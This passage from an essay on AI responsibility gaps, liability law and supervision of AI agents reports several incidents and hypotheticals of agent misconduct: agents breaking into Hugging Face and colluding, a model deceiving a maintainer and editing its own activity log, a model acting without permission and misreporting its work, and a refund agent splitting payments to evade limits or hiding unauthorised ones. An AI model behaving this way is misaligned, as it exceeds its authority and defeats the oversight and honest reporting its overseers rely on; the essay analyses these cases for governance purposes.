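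Caulfield and Laufer also recommend asking, before anything goes wrong, what a company's duties are, so that we can judge afterwards whether it fulfilled them. This advice is useful for AI too. If developers have a duty to test for accidental deletions and users to keep backups, many apparent gaps in responsibility are cases where someone failed to fulfill a specific duty.

### List's proposal

List argues for closing the gap before an AI system goes into use. As *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply by Michael Da Silva, explains, List takes his definition of a gap from Johannes Himmelreich. A responsibility gap exists if and only if:

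- something that isn't an individual human does what would make a human responsible, such as misdiagnosing a patient;
- nobody can be held fully responsible for it.

Developers, owners and users are responsible only as far as their roles contributed to the decision. List thinks that if they were all diligent, it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible for everything the system does.

List therefore proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its engineers have built it to function as a moral agent, by criteria much like Pettit's, or someone has agreed in advance to take over liability for the harm it causes. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes, but he has many military, medical and financial uses in mind.

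Suppose a hospital wants to use a system that diagnoses cancer without a doctor. Nobody knows how to build one that meets the moral condition, so its manufacturer would have to sign an agreement. If the system missed a tumour, the patient could claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving that anyone had been careless. List compares this to the strict liability that some company owners and managers already face, for instance when unsafe food makes people ill. He adds that it would give developers a reason to make their systems safer.

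#### Da Silva's objections to moral AI

Da Silva thinks it is too much to demand moral AI. We may not be able to build it, and we could lose a great deal by waiting. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 100 patients in every 1,000 and a system misdiagnoses 60. Keeping the system out of hospitals because it isn't a moral agent would cause 40 extra misdiagnoses per 1,000 patients. A regulator could instead check the system's performance and withdraw it if it became dangerous, as regulators do with medicines.

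Morality alone also wouldn't compensate anyone. List says companies must be able to hold funds to pay the people they harm. Da Silva expects that unless an AI system becomes a legal person, its developer will hold the money, and the case will then be one of ordinary corporate responsibility.

These are good reasons not to require moral AI, but List doesn't require it. His proposal would allow the cancer system if somebody took over liability. So the disagreement is mainly about whether such liability agreements are acceptable.

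#### Da Silva's objections to transferring liability

Da Silva argues that it is unjust to make one person fully liable just so that somebody is. List recognised AI agency to avoid blaming people for what they didn't control, so Da Silva finds it odd to hold one of those people fully liable afterwards. The injustice would be worst in List's high-stakes settings, because a mistaken military strike can do far more harm than a batch of bad food. Da Silva also sees no reason why one party should bear the cost of diagnostic errors when society as a whole benefits from better diagnoses.

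He also doubts that anyone is a suitable candidate. A company consists of its members, and some of them accept liability when they take up their positions. Nobody has this relationship to an AI system. A programmer loses track of a system that keeps changing after it is sold, and the hospital that bought it may not notice every change.

The charge of injustice is persuasive only if liability implies blame. The employer who pays for the careless mopping doesn't have to feel guilty, and neither does a manufacturer that pays for a missed tumour. If the manufacturer agreed to the terms beforehand, priced the system accordingly and kept the profit, it is hard to see how making it pay would be unjust. Da Silva considers this reply and answers that we would still have to find someone who could justifiably accept the role. He thinks the only plausible candidates are people who have already agreed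 to answer for the company that makes the system, in which case the rule comes from company law and not from anything special about AI. He may be right, but a regulator could still adopt List's rule.

Da Silva's alternative is no-fault insurance, which would pay injured patients from a common fund. Suppose 200,000 patients a year use diagnostic systems, 20 of them suffer serious harm, and each receives 500,000 dollars:

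> 20 × 500,000 / 200,000 = 50 dollars per patient

A charge of 50 dollars for each diagnosis would compensate everyone without making anybody liable for more than they deserve. But if every manufacturer pays the same charge, a careless one saves money on testing while its competitors pay for most of the resulting harm. The fund could charge manufacturers more if their systems cause more harm, as car insurers do with drivers. This would create some of the incentives that List wants from strict liability, though it would also make manufacturers pay for harm that wasn't their fault.

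### Whether the word "agent" shields people

Some critics worry less about a responsibility gap than about companies using AI agents as an excuse. If a company can say that its agent made the decision, people may stop asking who designed the agent, who chose to use it, and who profited. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) argues that when ethically significant behaviour is at issue, we should view AI as the outcome of a political process in which people with conflicting aims settle what a system will do. Dai wants to ask whether that process was legitimate and whether its result was right, whereas testing a language model on moral dilemmas, as if it were a person with a character, directs attention to the model.

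She also doubts that a language model could be held responsible even on an undemanding view of agency. It might represent complex moral judgments, but that doesn't give it control over what happens, because it may have no way to take the action it judges better. This objection is stronger for a chatbot, which can only produce text, than for an agent that can run commands and move files.

A company may still be responsible for deleted files even if its AI agent deleted them. When an employee does something wrong, we often hold both the employee and the employer responsible, so even if AI systems were full moral agents, their makers wouldn't automatically escape responsibility. Calling something an agent in the legal sense usually makes its principal, the party it acts for, more liable.

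Avoiding the word "agent" would also do little to prevent the excuse. A spokesman who says "a technical error occurred" draws attention away from people just as effectively, without suggesting that anything acted. It is better to follow every statement about what an AI agent did by asking what its developer and user did.

If people are to blame only for what they could foresee, a company can exploit the responsibility gap by not testing its product. It will then know less about the product than a careful competitor would, and can more honestly say that the harm surprised it. We should therefore judge developers by what they would have known if they had made a reasonable effort, much as commanders are judged under military law by what they should have known.

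### Legal persons and moral agents

A more direct way to give an AI system the means to answer for harm is to make it a legal person, which wouldn't require anyone to show that it is a moral agent. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, whether it belongs to an individual or a collective, and whether its bearer is human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. The verdicts in the table are Fourie's, but most of the examples are added for illustration.

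| Combination | Example | Fourie's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| individual, moral, human | an adult who breaks a promise | conventional |
| individual, legal, human | an adult who signs a lease | conventional |
| collective, legal, non-human | a company that sues a supplier | conventional |
| collective, moral, human | a nation that shares guilt for an atrocity | contested |
| collective, legal, human | a nation that owes reparations for it | contested |
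| collective, moral, non-human | a company that deserves blame for an oil spill | contested |
| individual, legal, non-human | an AI agent that is liable for its own debts | controversial |
| individual, moral, non-human | an AI agent that deserves blame for a lie | controversial |

An AI agent, like a company, could have a different status in law than in morality. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the conditions for moral agency, but suggests that lawmakers might consider legal agency for very capable systems whose behaviour can't be adequately traced to a particular human decision. This would add a layer of accountability without replacing the responsibility of developers, owners and those who deploy the systems.

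In a 1992 article, "Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences", the legal scholar Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee and manage property for somebody else's benefit. One objection was that a program couldn't compensate the beneficiary if it mismanaged the property. Solum replied that it could be insured. Another objection was that nobody could punish it. Bhargava and Velasquez quote his answer that this problem isn't unique to AI, since companies are also legal persons and subject to criminal liability though they aren't human.

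In February 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with damage caused by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, a registration number for each robot and, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good the damage they caused. Parliament also stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

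More than 150 experts signed an open letter against the proposal in 2018. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant had warned in 2017 that people could use such legal persons to protect themselves from liability. In October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they cause nearly always results from somebody building, using or interfering with them.

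#### What makes a company workable as a legal person

To be useful to its creditors, a company needs at least three things besides legal personhood, and current AI agents lack them.

The first is *assets*. A company owns property separately from its shareholders, and a court can order it to pay from that property. Suppose an AI agent has $1 million in its account and causes $5 million of damage. If nobody else is liable, the victims lose $4 million. This can also happen with a company, since shareholders usually aren't liable for its debts. Lawmakers limit the problem with rules on insurance and accounting, and courts sometimes make the people behind a sham company pay. An AI person would need similar rules, and people would again provide much of the protection.

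A company has officers, who can receive a claim, explain a decision, hand over documents and carry out a court's order. If they refuse, a judge can fine or imprison them. An AI agent might explain itself fluently, but to make it obey, a judge would have to order a human to change its settings or switch it off.

Finally, a public register lists each company's name and address, so creditors can identify who owes them money. AI agents can be copied, which makes it hard to say which one to blame and also makes it unclear what a register entry would cover. If each copy were a separate legal person, an owner could move a valuable business to a new copy and leave the debts with the old one.

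Engineers and lawmakers could supply all of this by giving an agent an account, compulsory insurance, a human representative and a registered identity that nobody may copy. But this would be very close to setting up a company and letting the AI system run its business, where the law already establishes who can be sued. Making the system a separate legal person would help only where no existing company or person could sensibly take on the debts.

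### What courts and legislatures have done

Courts and legislatures have so far mostly kept liability with people and companies. The best-known case concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked it about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. A page it linked to said the airline didn't accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

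In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay Jake Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees, over inaccurate information from its chatbot. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot's answers were accurate.

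The argument would have been weak even if the chatbot had been an agent, because companies are regularly liable for what their human representatives tell customers. The tribunal also didn't need to know whether the chatbot understood what it had said. The case shows that Matthias's responsibility gap can be small in practice, since Air Canada could easily have checked its chatbot's answers against its own rules. But this was a small claim, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts.

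California has turned a similar principle into a statute. AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the alleged harm. A company in Air Canada's position therefore couldn't escape liability in California by arguing that its chatbot had acted independently.

Under the statute, defendants may not argue that the system acted by itself, but they can still dispute that it caused the harm, point to the fault of others, or argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm. This last argument is very close to Matthias's. If the harm was unforeseeable and the claim depends on negligence, the victim may still receive nothing.

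Several other American states have addressed AI personhood. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, along with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property or serving as company officers. Such measures prevent anyone from shifting liability to an AI system that has no assets, but they don't in themselves make any human liable. If nobody was negligent and no strict liability rule applies, the victim bears the loss.

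A 2024 European Union directive on defective products covers some of these cases. It counts software as a product, and an injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer therefore can't treat learning as something that happens outside its product, as Matthias's lift maker tried to do. But the directive covers only injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it doesn't help someone like Moffatt, who only lost money on a fare.

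### Who answered for the incidents of 2026

Fourie observes that nobody has ascribed the unauthorised actions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2026 to a particular agent, whether the companies or the developers who set up the tests. That may be right about blame, but people did answer in the sense of giving an account. OpenAI and Anthropic each published one, and OpenAI let METR's investigators examine what its agents had done. Nobody expected the agents themselves to answer to Hugging Face. But an explanation is not compensation or an admission of fault, and a company that investigates itself decides much of what the public learns.

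AISI's security test is a harder case because Anthropic built Mythos 5, while AISI chose the task and test conditions. Each could say it hadn't foreseen that the model would try to deceive a real software maintainer, and that may be a reasonable excuse for the first such incident. AISI has now published what happened, so a laboratory that repeated the test under the same conditions could not use that excuse.

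## What agency changes for human oversight

Liability rules determine who pays after an AI agent has done harm, while supervisors try to prevent the harm. They have to do this without waiting for philosophers to agree on whether the agent has beliefs or could deserve blame. If an online shop lets an AI agent answer complaints and issue refunds, for example, the manager must decide how much it may refund, when it needs her approval, and who checks its work.

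Most of these decisions depend only on what the system can do and how often it goes wrong. An agent that can empty the shop's account needs a payment limit, whether a wrong payment would come from a plan or a misread order number. AI companies set some of their safeguards this way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, put GPT-6 Astra in the company's "Critical" category for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore required stronger safeguards without first having to decide whether Astra wanted anything.

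Agency matters when a system may respond to the supervision itself. Suppose the agent gets one refund in 100 wrong, a reviewer would catch 80% of those mistakes, and each review costs 4 dollars. A review is worth its cost if:

> p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the refund is wrong, d is the share of mistakes the reviewer catches, L is the loss from a wrong refund, and c is the cost of the review. With these figures, L must exceed 500 dollars, so the manager lets the agent issue refunds of up to 500 dollars by itself and requires approval for larger ones.

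This limit is sensible if the agent's mistakes don't depend on it. But an agent whose goal is to close complaints quickly might pay a doubtful $2,000 claim in four parts, much as employees sometimes split an invoice to stay under a spending limit. The manager would then need a second limit on the total paid to each customer, and would have reason to look for other ways the agent could get around her rules.

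| Decision | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Which tools and accounts to give the system | what it could do with them |
| How often to check its work | how often it goes wrong, and at what cost |
| Whether one barrier is enough | whether it looks for another way when something blocks it |
| Whether its own report can replace a check | whether the report is accurate, and whether the system's goals affect what it leaves out |
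| Whether to rely on its moral judgment instead of limits | whether it is a moral agent |

The third and fourth rows concern only the kind of intentional agency that List's explanatory test can detect. The manager can plan for workarounds without knowing whether the agent has experiences.

### Four scores for a system

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give each system an "agentic profile" of four scores from 0 to 5. They don't require an agent to have mental states like ours, so their profile has no counterpart to intentionality, the fifth of Dung's dimensions.

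*Autonomy*, in the engineering sense, ranges from level 0, where the system can do only what its principal dictates, to level 5, where it performs every task without oversight. *Goal complexity* increases from a single goal that the system pursues directly to many subgoals that it must balance and put in order. At level 5 the system can also generate its own goals. *Generality* increases from one task to the full range of human cognitive tasks.

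*Efficacy* combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set the levels out in a grid, which works out as a simple sum for any system that does more than observe:

> efficacy = impact (1 to 3) + environment (0 to 2)

A system's efficacy is the sum of its impact and environment scores. Impact is constrained, intermediate or comprehensive. The environment scores 0 if it is simulated, 1 if the system affects the outside world only through people, and 2 if it is physical. The Go program AlphaGo has constrained impact (1) in a simulated environment (0), so its efficacy is 1. A Waymo self-driving car has intermediate impact (2) in a physical environment (2), so its efficacy is 4.

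The scores in the table are Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's. The last column applies their general advice to the two systems.

| | AlphaGo | Waymo car | What follows for supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | 4 | People start AlphaGo's games and deal with faults. The car needs continuous monitoring and a way to override it. |
| Efficacy | 1 | 4 | Basic controls are enough for a board game. The car needs thorough safety measures and an assessment of the harm it could do. |
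| Goal complexity | 2 | 4 | Wins and losses show how well AlphaGo plays. Testers must also judge how the car balances safety, speed and comfort. |
| Generality | 1 | 2 | Rules for one field are enough in both cases. |

The two systems differ by only one level in autonomy, so most of the difference in supervision comes from what they can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that a system's profile can change while its model stays the same. A model that only drafts replies to customers gets a higher efficacy score once someone connects it to the payment system, and its supervisors should then reassess it.

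The efficacy grid is hard to apply to software agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need a person to carry out their actions, but they didn't handle physical objects, so neither of the two higher categories of environment fits them. A score based on an agent's confinement to a test is also valid only while the agent stays confined. A supervisor should ask what the agent could reach if confinement failed, as well as what it can reach now.

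### What a principal cannot see

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also recommend the economic and legal analysis of principals and agents. A principal is at a disadvantage because her agent knows things she doesn't and does things she doesn't watch. Someone selling a house, for example, can't tell how much a buyer told the estate agent he would pay, or whether the estate agent telephoned the other buyers. She can limit the estate agent's authority by setting a minimum price, require her own signature on the sale, and ask to see the estate agent's records.

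A programmer has the same difficulty with a coding agent that reads 300 files, runs 60 commands and summarizes this work in ten lines. If she checked every step, the agent would save her little time.

The cause of the trouble may be different, however. An estate agent may want a higher commission or a free afternoon. A coding agent gets neither, but it may still depart from what the programmer wants because her instructions were incomplete or its training rewarded something slightly different. So she needs limits and checks even if the agent has no selfish motive.

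The law of agency also has rules about when an agent may delegate work to others, which matter for systems such as Mollick's orchestrator. If the shop's agent may pay out at most 500 dollars, the agents it starts shouldn't be able to pay more on its behalf. The harness can ensure this by giving them no permission that the first agent lacks and by counting all their payments toward the same limit.

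### Which of a company's tools carry over

*Defined authority* carries over well to AI agents. A company that forbids a clerk to sign large contracts relies mostly on her obedience, but a harness can block a forbidden command. The software may have gaps, however. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions, and that the company then stopped the training run and temporarily halted similar work.

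*Records* may work even better for agents than for people, since a harness can log every request an agent makes. The log has to be kept where the agent can't edit it, because Mythos 5 altered its earlier activity when challenged. Somebody also has to read the log, or have another program search it for payments that look like parts of a larger one.

*Separation of duties* means that the person who requests a payment can't also approve it. A company can give these jobs to two AI agents, but the benefit depends on how differently they fail. Suppose the first agent makes a serious mistake in 2% of its tasks. If the second misses a tenth of these mistakes, 0.2% of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If both run on the same model and the second misses half, the figure is 1%. The company must also prevent the two agents from making arrangements with each other, which OpenAI failed to do before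 the attack on Hugging Face.

Employers influence employees through pay, promotion, reputation and the threat of dismissal, but these tools mostly don't work on AI agents. They rely on an employee remembering the past and caring about her future. An AI agent typically has no salary, and a new run may have no record of the old one. A shop that uses an AI agent can "dismiss" it by switching to another supplier, which protects the shop but probably doesn't deter the agent.

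Chai and Railton are more hopeful. They argue that AI agents can experience setbacks and gains in pursuing their goals, so limiting an agent's resources or freedom of action could teach it something. They also expect reputation to matter more as agents trade and form alliances, because agents can keep track of what others have done. This could work for agents that have a lasting memory and learn from such penalties, but most current agents don't. Chai and Railton acknowledge that it can be hard even to identify the agent responsible for an outcome. Penalties and reputation are of little use when that agent can't be identified.

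Employers also rely on workers to observe unstated limits, though they rarely notice this. Few shops, for example, need a rule against breaking into a supplier's office to look up a price. Chai and Railton point out that humans have a long history of selection for cooperative capacities and emotions, while AI agents learn from human data without that inheritance. Supervisors may therefore have to state and enforce limits for AI agents that they would never mention to a new clerk.

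### Why useful agents are risky

Chai and Railton argue that the features that make agency good for solving problems also make it risky. An agent with so little freedom that it rarely caused trouble would be of little use. A passenger in a driverless taxi names a destination and lets the car choose the turns, which she could not specify in advance because nobody knows which roads will be blocked. An agent that can form intermediate goals in this way could also protect itself against being switched off, deceive whoever monitors it, or quietly acquire resources, if any of these would help it finish its task.

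OpenAI faced a version of this problem in September 2026, when it scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the company's testers found that the model pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when this could be unsafe. They also found that it didn't always accurately report what it had or hadn't done.

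These are failures to do the two things a principal most needs from an agent: stay within its authority and tell her what it did. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model had improved on "model laziness", meaning that it less often stopped before finishing a task. According to Digital Trends, Jain also said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

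For example, an agent that gives up whenever it can't open a folder will leave many tasks unfinished, but one that always looks for another way in will sometimes open folders that somebody locked on purpose. The agent has to distinguish a fault from a prohibition, and the two can look alike while it is working. This doesn't establish that the improvement in persistence caused the overstepping, since OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause.

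OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), before OpenAI extended its internal use of the new model, it also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them.

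Infobae notes that the new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its lighter companion, GPT-6.2 Sol, more often leave out the obstacles they met when they report on their work, and that OpenAI is investigating why. Such omissions may be less serious than misreporting an action, but they can hide an agent's decision to work around an obstacle. Users should therefore check important work against the log as well as the agent's summary.

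### Whether anyone should build fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, want a limit on autonomy itself. They wrote the paper at Hugging Face, the year before OpenAI's agents broke into the company. Their argument is roughly this:

> The more control people give up to an AI system, the greater the risks to people. Full autonomy means giving up all control, and it has no clear benefit. So nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

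Their scale has five levels. The examples in the table apply it to the shop's complaints.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | nothing that the program does next | the program displays the model's summary of a complaint |
| Router | which of several paths the program takes | the model sends the complaint to refunds or deliveries |
| Tool call | which tool runs, and with what inputs | the model chooses the refund tool and the amount |
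| Multi-step agent | which steps to take, and when to stop | the model checks orders and writes to the customer until it has settled the complaint |
| Fully autonomous agent | new code, which it writes and runs | the model writes and runs a payment program of its own |

Mitchell and colleagues compare benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. They accept that more autonomous systems can be more helpful and efficient, but mistakes also build up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and nothing corrects a mistake, a run of 50 steps is free of mistakes only about 60% of the time. The important change for security comes at the top level of autonomy, where an agent writes and runs its own code and may create breaches that its developers didn't foresee. At lower levels, developers control which code the agent can use and can block communication with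 outsiders.

The argument doesn't depend on AI systems being agents in the philosophical sense. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that AI systems are, because these systems aren't known to have mental states such as beliefs and desires. Mitchell and colleagues therefore conclude that the value philosophers see in agency can't be used to offset the risks.

One weakness is the definition of full autonomy. Under the scale's description, an ordinary coding agent is fully autonomous once it writes and runs a test, even if it can't reach anything outside one folder. Elsewhere, Mitchell and colleagues add that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints". The thesis is much more plausible with this condition, but it no longer counts against coding agents that stay within firm limits, and the main question becomes whether those limits hold.

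Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reach a similar but more qualified conclusion. They consider full autonomy undesirable unless a system's effects are wholly contained, its capabilities are significantly limited, and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably does what people intend. For example, a program that plays Go against itself unsupervised may offer no benefit over a supervised one, but it seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

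Other opponents defend full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues mention the views that it could help us understand human intelligence or make up for human errors. Another view they mention is that any artificial general intelligence (a system as capable as people across most tasks) would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over such a system. That seems right, because the help its supporters hope for against climate change or hunger would come from its abilities, not from people being unable to stop it.

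Chai and Railton's work suggests a stronger reply, that safety itself requires some autonomy. A driverless car can't consult anyone before it brakes for a child, and an agent that does whatever its user demands is only as safe as its user. Chai and Railton compare AI agents with children, who at three or four begin to resist adults' requests that they see as harmful or unfair. They want AI agents to develop similarly independent judgment through something like an upbringing.

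This counts against complete obedience, but not against the kind of human control Mitchell and colleagues want. An agent can refuse to help with a fraud without having the power to stop its user from switching it off. Similarly, the car can brake by itself while its company can still recall it. The comparison with children has another limit. Parents give a child more freedom as they see how she behaves when she thinks nobody is watching. It is harder to find out how a model behaves unobserved when it may recognise a test, and Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

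Human control may also be weaker than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. People discovered the error because they could compare different warning systems. But someone who approves 400 of an agent's requests a day, with only the agent's own explanations to go on, may soon stop reading the requests. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people are more likely to trust a system wrongly if it is usually right. So it may be safer to ask for approval of ten important actions a day than of all 400.

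A last objection is that a ban wouldn't work. Chai and Railton think we probably can't control the development of highly capable agents indefinitely, because the ability to build them is widespread and hard to monitor. This is a reason to prepare for such agents, but a company may still be wrong to build one.

### Predicting an agent without misreading it

Supervisors often need to explain an agent's behaviour by its goals. METR traced part of the attack on Hugging Face to a false belief about how the scorer worked, which an engineer could correct. A manager who thinks of her refund agent as trying to close complaints can predict that it will be too generous to persistent customers, and can check for this before it costs much.

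Calling an AI agent "lazy" or "deceptive" risks attributing human motives to it. A lazy employee saves herself effort and may work harder if her manager is watching, but as far as anyone knows, a model that stops early isn't sparing itself anything. Chai and Railton think the risk of misunderstanding is much greater with AI agents than with people, whose bodies and development are so similar to our own.

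Suppose the refund agent's report leaves out a payment that it wasn't authorised to make. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The harness replaced the older part of the text with a summary, and the payment got lost.
- The agent's training rewarded short, confident reports.
- The agent left the payment out because mentioning it would have led the manager to stop the task.

Each explanation calls for a different remedy. The manager can solve the first problem with a better log, and the developer can work on the second by changing the training. The third calls for tighter permissions and checks that the agent can't anticipate. To find out which explanation is right, the manager could compare many reports. If the agent is concealing things, it is likely to omit unauthorised payments more often than authorised ones of the same size and age, and to do so more often when it has information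 indicating that nobody will check. If it does neither, it probably isn't trying to deceive anyone.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) breaks the question up in a similar way. It lists separate tests for obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and avoiding deception of users, including one with a broken search tool. A supervisor can use the results without deciding what the model "really" wanted.

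She can also predict an agent's behaviour from its goals without treating it as someone who owes her an explanation. At the symposium that Facal describes, Alexis Morin-Martel drew on a distinction made by the philosopher P. F. Strawson. We take the participant stance when we treat others as answerable and expect them to explain themselves or apologise, and the objective stance when we treat them as something to manage. The objective stance suits the supervision of present AI agents, since an agent that apologises may still act the same way next time. Morin-Martel worried that people who can no longer tell humans from AI systems may start to take the objective stance towards humans too. Labels showing which is which would help in a company where both answer messages under a first name.

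### Supervising the companies

Pay and reputation have little influence on an AI agent, but they matter a great deal to the company that sells it. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the board. These commitments apply to the companies rather than their AI systems, so nobody had to settle whether the systems are agents before signing. But the accord is voluntary, and a company that breaks it risks its reputation rather than a legal penalty.

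The public is also much like a principal, because a company knows more about its models than outsiders do. OpenAI set the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, ran the tests and decided not to release it. That decision is some evidence that internal controls can work, even when a company has a launch planned. Outsiders still can't tell how often a company releases a model that nearly failed. An external auditor could find out, provided the auditor chooses which records to examine rather than the company.
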